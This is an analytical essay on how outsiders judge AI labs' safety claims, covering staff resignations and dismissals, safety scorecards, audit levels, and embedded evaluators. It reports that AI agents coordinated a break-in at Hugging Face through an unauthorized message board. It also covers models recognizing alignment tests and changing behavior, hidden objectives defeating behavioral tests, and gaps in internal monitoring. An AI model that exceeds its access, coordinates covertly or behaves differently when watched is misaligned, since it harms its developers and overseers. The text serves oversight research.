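Employees can see much of what outsiders can't, so their actions are a different kind of evidence. Jacob Coxon, whom TechRadar calls one of Anthropic's leading researchers, resigned shortly before the first essay. He told the BBC that unless AI development slowed down, there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future".

Resigning from a company that is about to go public can be expensive, depending on how many shares the employee already owns and can keep. Few people would do it to promote their former employer's products, so Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believed what he said. It also makes the industry's warnings harder to dismiss as marketing.

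Coxon's resignation is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's safety measures, because Coxon's warning was about the speed of the whole field. Amodei soon made a milder version of the same argument. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 was more informative about the company, because he made a specific complaint about computing power that journalists could investigate. The number of people who didn't resign also matters. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates. In a workforce of that size, somebody would probably leave in alarm even if the company was unusually careful.

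In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. With so many signatories, the letter avoids the problem of relying on one person. They included Amodei, two other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Most of the signatories probably risked little, because they were agreeing with their employers. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours of its publication. People who signed before they knew what their employers would do took a greater risk. The signatories also called for a mechanism that would cover everyone, so none of them was asking their own company to fall behind. The letter is good evidence that concern is widespread among people who build these systems, but it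 isn't evidence of whether a particular lab's safeguards work.

Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer pauses. The companies attributed the pauses to the accidents, which had also prompted the letter, so it is hard to tell how much difference the letter made. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the labs were pausing some work and slowing some releases, but that "neither is stopping". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable across the industry, and objected to labs deciding case by case.

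### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. A week later, the three denied wrongdoing in a public letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI responded on X that an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

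According to Chan, the researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

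In Balesni's case, the two sides seem to agree that he shared something but disagree about whether he was allowed to. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the materials and the rules. A lab might have good reason to dismiss someone over a serious leak, because leaked technical details could help competitors or attackers. But it could also use a minor breach as an excuse to remove people who were telling an evaluator too much. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to rule this out.

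Whichever account is true, the dismissals make it safer for other employees to say less. The letter warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" in ways that had been an ordinary part of the job, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). An employee who wonders whether to answer an evaluator's question now knows that three people lost their jobs after a dispute over sharing information. OpenAI hasn't explained exactly what they did wrong, so the employee doesn't know how to avoid the same mistake.

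OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing secrets by publishing its rules for talking to outside evaluators, with examples of what staff may share, or by asking someone independent to review the case. The dismissed researchers also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

### When silence from staff is reassuring

Jacob Young's argument about whistleblowers depends on employees being willing to speak up. If they are, their silence is evidence that a pause is real, but readers learn little from that silence if employees are afraid to complain.

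Suppose a lab announces a pause and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that it is fake. If it is fake, 50 employees would know. If each of them has a 5% chance of telling the public, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. When weeks pass and nobody speaks, the reader can lower the probability that the pause is fake to about 2%.

If each employee's chance of speaking out falls to 0.5% after some dismissals, the chance that anyone exposes a fake pause is only about 22%. After the same silence, the reader should still think there is a 16% chance that the pause is fake. Outsiders see the same silence in both cases, so to know how reassured to be, they need to know how safe employees feel speaking out. Labs don't usually publish that.

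The real difference could be larger or smaller, because employees influence each other's decisions. One person who speaks safely may encourage others, and one dismissal can silence a whole team. The number of people who know also varies by claim. Dozens of employees would notice a secret training run, but perhaps only a few executives know whether a November start date was ever realistic. When so few people know, there might never be a whistleblower, even at a lab with brave and well-protected staff.

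OpenAI's dismissals show why readers can't assume that Young's argument about the November delay holds at every lab. They don't directly undermine the argument for Anthropic, because they don't show that Anthropic's employees are afraid to speak. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic may provide another way to check its claims, since they can ask for records without waiting for someone to come forward. They will still depend partly on conversations with staff, and Korbak says he lost his job because of a conversation of this kind.

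## Scorecards that compare companies' words with their published conduct

Outsiders can compare what a lab promised with what it has published since, even if its employees stay silent. Most engineers don't have time to do this for a dozen companies, so several research groups do it and publish scores. The best-known scorecards use different tests and sometimes rank the same company very differently.

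### Turning a promise into a test

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. The three-page document did not define what would count as keeping a commitment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on them.

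In the third commitment, the companies promised to protect the weights of their unreleased models. They would limit access to people whose jobs require it, set up "a robust insider threat detection program", and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". The researchers made each of these phrases an indicator with its own criterion, and they did not count general statements about cloud security.

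| Indicator | What the company had to show | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure storage | Security controls that specifically protect the weights | Yes, it described secure research environments | Yes, it described two-person controls and other measures |
| Insider threats | A program to detect insider threats to its models or AI services | No evidence found | Yes, its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that one existed |
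| Limited access | Access to the weights only for staff who need it | Yes, it described a service that manages access | No, it described access tools but didn't say they covered the weights |

Both companies scored 67% on this commitment. Anthropic lost its point over the wording of a policy, and may well have restricted access to its weights anyway. The companies had promised a "robust" program, but any program could earn the point. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that its security standard wasn't expected to stop, a change that would not have cost it that point.

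Companies scored lower on protecting model weights than on any other commitment. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The two figures differ because of Palantir, a software company that received full marks by default because it doesn't seem to develop leading models. The average for all 16 companies is 22.9% with those marks and 17% if Palantir gets zero. Ten of the other 15 companies scored zero.

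Across all 30 indicators, OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%, which means that the researchers found enough public evidence for about half the indicators, not that the companies kept about half their promises. The researchers used only what companies had published themselves by December 31, 2024, and gave a zero where a company had published nothing. They excluded press reports and leaks, so Fortune's account of OpenAI giving its safety team too few chips could not lower the company's score.

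The order of the top companies means very little. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one indicator, but the two researchers who separately scored every indicator initially disagreed on about seven per company (117 of the 480 scores) before the team settled on final scores. Anthropic also received all four points for watermarking (marking images and audio as machine-made) because it doesn't make models that produce either.

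### Scoring what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many uses. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover inputs such as data and computing power; the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and how people use it. The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. The December 2025 edition is the latest on the project's web page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

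The average had been 58 in 2024, but companies didn't necessarily become that much more secretive. The team replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators, making some stricter, and scored a different set of companies. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and only seven agreed, down from 14 the year before. One that refused said it was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. The researchers compiled the evidence for six companies that hadn't submitted reports, including Anthropic and xAI. All 13 could then dispute their scores or point to more information, which raised the average by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. Some of that gain came from correcting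 mistakes, but the process also favors companies with staff to spare for the correspondence.

One indicator covers how a company divides its computing power among the teams that build and release its model. Similar information about safety teams would have helped outsiders check OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote a fifth of its compute to safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic earned none of the nine points for disclosing compute, while IBM and the business software company Writer earned all nine.

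### Grades from a panel of experts

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent of these scorecards and the only one that relies mainly on expert judgment. Its fourth edition, published in July, grades nine companies in six areas. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, and could weight the indicators within each area as they chose.

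Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences and hide larger ones. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of another C+. Google DeepMind also got a C, with a score of 2.01. The overall score also gives all six areas equal weight, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information counts as much as its D+ for existential safety. The existential safety grade is more relevant to a reader who mainly worries about catastrophe.

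Some indicators measure agreement with a point of view more than they measure safety. For instance, the institute records whether each company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and controllable. A company could have excellent safeguards and still oppose the ban. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

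Five of the nine companies answered the survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, had called the participation of five companies in the previous edition "a win for transparency". xAI answered last time but not this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Its practices may have got worse, or the panel may have had less information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges in general terms that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official reports are true because it can't check them independently.

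Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The panel called this "moving goalposts". Anthropic still got the best grade for its safety framework, a B-, because the panel judged the whole document and found more serious gaps in the other companies' frameworks.

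The evidence stops at June 3, before the summer's accidents and training pauses. OpenAI led in risk assessment, with a C+, in the same month that it disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. One accident doesn't prove the grade wrong, and a C+ is a modest grade. But risk assessment mostly covers how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and who else gets to test them, and a company can do this fairly well and still fail to contain a model during a test. The institute's written advice addressed this problem more directly than its grade did, telling OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before models are used broadly inside the company, instead of afterwards.

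### Where the rankings agree and differ

The table compares six companies. The institute grades Google DeepMind, and the other two scorecards cover Google as a whole.

| Company | White House commitments (to end of 2024) | Transparency Index (2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | 41 | C (2.01) |
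| Meta | 67% | About 30 | D+ (1.32) |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not graded |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | F (0.65) |

Meta ranks below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on all three scorecards, and xAI does badly on both that include it. These results are more reliable than the order of the top three, which differs on each scorecard. But the scorecards are not independent, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index, and all three projects rely heavily on the same company documents. If a company's system card were misleading, the error could easily appear in all three.

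IBM's results differ most. It earned all 34 Transparency Index points for disclosing what went into its model, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Many of these points cover topics like water use and the sources of licensed data, which have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which want to know whether a model's training data could get them sued. IBM also estimates that it spent only about $10 million on its model, so it has less to hide from competitors.

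The White House study, by contrast, gave IBM no points for protecting its weights or for red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). A year later, IBM earned every point the Transparency Index offers for disclosing risks. IBM may have started doing more tests, or it may only have started describing them, so its score of 95 doesn't show that it is the safest company on the list.

OpenAI's fall from 83% to 35% has a similar explanation. Excluding the 34 points about what went into the model, OpenAI scored at least 32 out of 66 and Anthropic at least 43. Much of what the two companies don't disclose is the same. Anthropic also earned all but two of the points that OpenAI earned.

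Wan and colleagues scored five large companies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and all five ranked in the middle of their index. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very high one. In the White House study, the Forum's six members took the top six places. They are the companies most likely to red-team their models and share information about risks, and that study has several indicators for both.

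### When a system card is late or missing

Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its model card (Google's name for a system card) about three weeks later. To pass the Transparency Index's indicator on this, a company must test a model's risks before release and publish the results at the time of release. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs passed. Google failed with Gemini 2.5, and xAI failed with Grok 3.

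The most similar test in the White House study required a company to publish its safety evaluations but set no deadline, so Google could have passed it with the same late card. Google did pass that test with an earlier model. The deadline matters because outsiders who read the results before a release can object while the company can still change its plans. The public was already using the model and could misuse it whatever Google called it, which weakens the argument Google might make that an experimental version doesn't need a finished card.

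A company's silence is stronger evidence of a problem when the company has few innocent reasons for it. Suppose a lab releases 100 new models. It finishes the safety tests by launch day for 80 of them and publishes a card that day for 72 of those 80. It has no card to publish for the other 20. Of the 28 models without a card, 20 have unfinished tests, so a reader who sees no card should raise the probability that the tests are unfinished from 20% to about 71%.

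Now suppose that 80 of 100 labs protect their weights well, but 40 of those say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. Of the 20 labs with weak protection, 16 also say nothing. The chance that a silent lab has weak protection is then 16 in 56, or about 29%, which is not much above the original 20%. This is why a missing system card is much more informative than missing details about security. Leading labs normally publish cards, and some of the most secretive labs have done so without giving away anything vital.

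A card published late still removes some of the suspicion, especially if it describes tests from before the launch. But readers still wonder whether the results influenced the decision to release.

The case against xAI is stronger because it is silent on so many subjects. For Grok 3, it earned none of the ten Transparency Index points for risks and safeguards. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no data from tests of whether its models could automate AI research. The company has published a safety framework, but the institute found nothing in it that connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Any one of these gaps could have an innocent explanation, such as keeping attackers from learning about a safeguard, but it is hard to think of one that would explain them all.

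### How a company can raise its score without reducing risk

A company can gain points by writing more. In the White House study, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point for protecting their weights. In the Transparency Index a year later, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures. The two groups overlap only partly, but Wan and colleagues credit their own index with prompting some of the new disclosures. Outsiders have learned something useful, but they can't tell whether any weights became harder to steal.

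A lab with an unusual defense against theft may be right to keep it secret and accept a lower score, but a lab can disclose something about its security without revealing the details. Anthropic and Google both cite security when they withhold other information, yet both published enough to earn the index's point for protecting model weights. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade this subject because companies disclose so little about it.

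Yes-or-no scoring also treats easy and difficult measures alike. In the White House study, a company earned one point for an insider threat program and one for supporting AI education. Amazon earned the education point with free courses. The researchers also gave credit for a positive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organizations earned it a point for protecting children, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

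Companies sometimes give themselves more credit than the researchers do. Salesforce counted its bug bounty program toward the commitment on outside reports of weaknesses, but it hadn't said that the program covered its AI systems, so it got no point. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information about risks by publishing documents about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public. They were more impressed by an Anthropic web page that lists the company's commitments and what it has done about each, because readers can use it to check the company's reasoning.

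A higher score is better evidence of real effort when earning it meant revealing something the company could have got wrong. Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM were the only companies in the Transparency Index that published tests of how well their safeguards work. Such a test can show that a safeguard is weak, a risk that a company almost entirely avoids if it only lists its safeguards. But none of the 13 companies published enough for outsiders to repeat those tests.

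### Do technical readers use the scores?

There is little sign that engineers or AI researchers use these scorecards to decide whether to believe a lab. Seven cues recurred in the Hacker News discussions of GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, and none was a scorecard grade. This is weak evidence, because those discussions were about particular models, and a yearly score for a whole company can't settle whether one model is dangerous.

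Better evidence exists for an older scorecard that rates technology companies on users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen, who interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups about it. Kogen found that the scorecard gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information that they could use in different ways. Some companies also responded to the 2024 Transparency Index by setting up internal procedures for preparing their disclosures. So a scorecard can change what a lab publishes through pressure from campaigners and journalists, even if no engineer looks at it.

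Engineers would probably get more from the evidence behind the scores than from the scores themselves. The software practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed cared much less about a contributor's profile than about evidence of testing, and a company's overall grade is a lot like a contributor's profile. The White House study lists a reason for every score and a source wherever the researchers found one. A security specialist who thinks education programs are irrelevant can ignore the points awarded for them and look up what each company disclosed about insider threats.

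The Future of Life Institute publishes only the averages of its seven reviewers' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential. Those grades would help explain how experts judge labs, because several of the reviewers are machine-learning professors and all of them read the same evidence. If as many reviewers gave a company a B as gave it a D, readers could see the same C as if everyone had agreed. Publishing the spread of grades, without names, would show where the reviewers disagree.

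## What outside inspectors can confirm

People who compile scorecards generally have to take a lab's documents as true, while inspectors can sometimes check whether they are. What an inspector can confirm depends mostly on how much the lab lets them see. Labs have let outsiders test unreleased models, read internal records, question staff and, since the summer of 2026, work on the premises for days or weeks at a time.

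### Four degrees of access

An inspector with access only to the public model can attack its safeguards as any customer could. A successful attack proves that a safeguard is weak, but a failed one proves much less because the next attacker may be more skilled or patient.

An inspector who gets access to a model before release can test versions with and without safeguards to see how much the safeguards achieve. The lab still has time to act on the results. But the inspector has to trust that the lab will release the same model with the same settings.

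Internal documents and interviews are much better for establishing whether a lab did what it announced. An inspector could have largely settled the argument about Anthropic's pretraining delay by reading the training schedule as it stood in October. Minutes and messages also give some evidence of motive, for instance if executives discussed a chip shortage for weeks before anyone mentioned safety. But people will write minutes carefully if they expect an inspector to read them.

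An inspector who stays inside the lab sees plans before anyone knows they will matter. The inspector can also check whether the lab keeps a measure in place, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research.

| Access | Did the lab do what it said? | Was safety the reason? | Does the measure reduce risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | Only for safeguards in the product | No evidence | A successful attack proves a weakness |
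| Early model | Only for the version tested | No evidence | Shows how much the safeguards add |
| Internal documents and staff | Yes, where the records are complete | Some evidence | Shows whether the lab's own tests were sound |
| Continuing presence | Yes, including whether the measure lasts | The best evidence available, but not proof | Adds accidents and near misses, but not catastrophes that haven't happened |

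### Levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could describe anything from a few weeks with a public model to years inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels so readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, auditors would check the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

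Auditors would examine the whole company, because a finding can be correct about one product but misleading about the rest of the company. A lab may guard its public chatbot well but give its own staff a riskier model with fewer restrictions. It may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Even if a product is secure, thieves may be able to steal the model's weights from a poorly protected research server. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls these "abstraction errors", and the higher levels are meant to rule out more of them.

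| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors see | What they can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
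| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Safety cases, compute records, samples of training logs, and staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, including its weights, and any system or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
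| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimated that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. For a leading lab, confidentiality and the shortage of qualified auditors are likely to be bigger obstacles than the cost, even at several million dollars a year.

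Level 2 depends on representative samples. If a lab made 200 decisions about internal releases and skipped a required safety check in 10 of them, an auditor who examined 20 decisions at random would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one violation. If the lab had skipped the check only once, the chance would be 10%. If the lab chose which 20 records to show, the auditor might find nothing, no matter how many violations there were. Readers of an audit report therefore need to know who picked the sample.

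Audit findings also go out of date. Under the proposal, every audit would list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and a conclusion would lapse automatically once an important assumption stopped being true. For example, a lab could not keep advertising an audit of a model it had since retrained.

Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that inspect labs and would get more work if labs adopted the proposal. This is a reason for some caution about how many audits the proposal recommends, but less of a reason to doubt the levels themselves, because the proposal describes what each kind of audit would miss.

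### What inspectors found in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work. The reviewers had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and they warned that their methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to game the review.

Inspectors had more access in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* resulted from a month-long pilot on the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because the four rivals took part together, none had to accept the disadvantage of opening up alone.

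METR also carried out several inspections of single companies. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) examined the Hugging Face break-in, and *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) described a test of how OpenAI monitors its own agents. The longest inspection led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table compares these with a shorter visit to Anthropic and a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

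| Inspection | Time | Access | Publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal monitoring (METR, March) | One person, three weeks | Some monitoring and security systems | Public account | Several weaknesses |
| Claude Mythos Preview (UK AI Security Institute, April) | Results within a week of the announcement | The restricted model | Public findings | The model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks |
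| OpenAI's internal monitoring (Rein and Kaufman, July to August) | Two people, three weeks | Source code, internal documents, about a dozen interviews | Public account; 61-page report for OpenAI only | Gaps, after which OpenAI changed its practice |
| The Hugging Face break-in (METR, August) | Three people, six days in total | On site at OpenAI | No important redactions except where noted | Agents had coordinated the attack on an unauthorized message board |
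| AI's effect on Anthropic's research (METR, August to October) | Eleven weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed |

Two outside inspectors found problems in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks, which shows that inspection can add to a lab's own checks. But one visit isn't enough, because it can't confirm later fixes. OpenAI later said it had fixed the weaknesses, but METR hadn't checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). Readers therefore had only the company's word that the problems were gone. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring.

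Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that inspectors at Anthropic studied data on performance, computing power and staffing, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one.

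Outsiders can't easily choose between those figures, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the inspectors had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible, since the inspection was about how to make AI progress faster. Readers now have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still can't check that judgment themselves.

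The same visit produced a public disagreement about Anthropic's August Risk Report, which had assessed the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers have more reason to take an inspector's favorable conclusions seriously when it also publishes unwelcome ones. But METR could not overrule Anthropic, which still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in its own policy.

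### What tests of behavior can't establish

Even with every version of a model, inspectors may still be unable to confirm some safety claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that testing what a model does can't support some of the claims that laws and official guidelines now rely on.

A test can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, because the tester sees the model use it. It is much harder to establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that concealed its objective during tests would produce the same results as a harmless one, so running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

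Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, which would show up in 5% of tests if the model couldn't recognize that it was being tested. After 100 clean tests, the inspector can lower that estimate to less than 0.1%. If the model recognizes 96 of the tests and behaves well in them, only the other four are informative, and the estimate falls only to about 8%. If it recognizes all 100, the estimate stays at 10%.

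The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts against its developers' intentions.

The 96% of results in which the model suspected a test can still be informative, because a model can consider that possibility and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. In a different set of tests, Anthropic reported that the suspicion shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audits. The results would also be a fair guide if the model were just as suspicious in ordinary use. To know how far to discount them, an inspector needs to compare the model's behavior with and without the suspicion.

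Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access needed for the evidence a law accepts and the access inspectors can normally get. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and studied seven of them closely. Each of the seven had at least one claim that went beyond what inspectors could check. California's SB 53 did particularly badly because it asks for evidence about catastrophic abilities that inspectors had no routine way to verify. The ratings assume the access typical in 2024 and 2025, so inspections in 2026 may have narrowed the gap, but only at labs that volunteered.

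One proposal is to limit how much weight laws give to behavioral tests and let inspectors study a model's internal workings. Inspectors could use a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. In research cited in the proposal, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

Those numbers are less reassuring when deception is rare. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers. That would greatly narrow the search, but it wouldn't settle whether any particular answer was deceptive. A probe might also miss kinds of deception unlike the examples used to build it. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods can't close the gap yet, so a lab that says it has ruled out hidden objectives is claiming more than an inspector can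 currently confirm.

### Evaluators who work inside the lab

Testing a finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Inspectors would have needed to see how the company used and monitored the model internally.

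The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would have continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. The September essay also explains why publishing more documents isn't enough: although Anthropic's reports already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

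On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. The program OpenAI announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. It includes METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*,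 from Transluce, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests and calls Transluce's access "not comparable" to an employee's.

Critics focused on what the assessors couldn't see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint may well keep quiet under that rule, especially after the October dismissals. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

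In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work but concluded that the program didn't meet Altman's commitment. Both judgments seem right, because the assessors in the pilots can answer useful questions about particular tests and training runs but can't give the general assurance that readers would reasonably have expected from the September promise.

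A more fundamental objection applies to Anthropic's program as well. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors the way Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

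Gyges is right that METR couldn't stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, but METR doesn't need that power to confirm whether Anthropic paused a training run. A handful of people with the right records could do this. Ending the arrangement would also attract attention, which gives Anthropic some reason not to do it. The comparison with banks would be much closer under the legislation Amodei proposed in November, which would require embedded evaluators. Until then, METR can provide information about Anthropic but can't restrain it.

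### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's incentives can matter. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change these rules for a randomly selected half of 473 plants over two years.

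Auditors were randomly assigned to the selected plants and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment changed several rules together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

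The nonprofits that inspect AI labs mostly don't take payment from them. METR relies on donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's case is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

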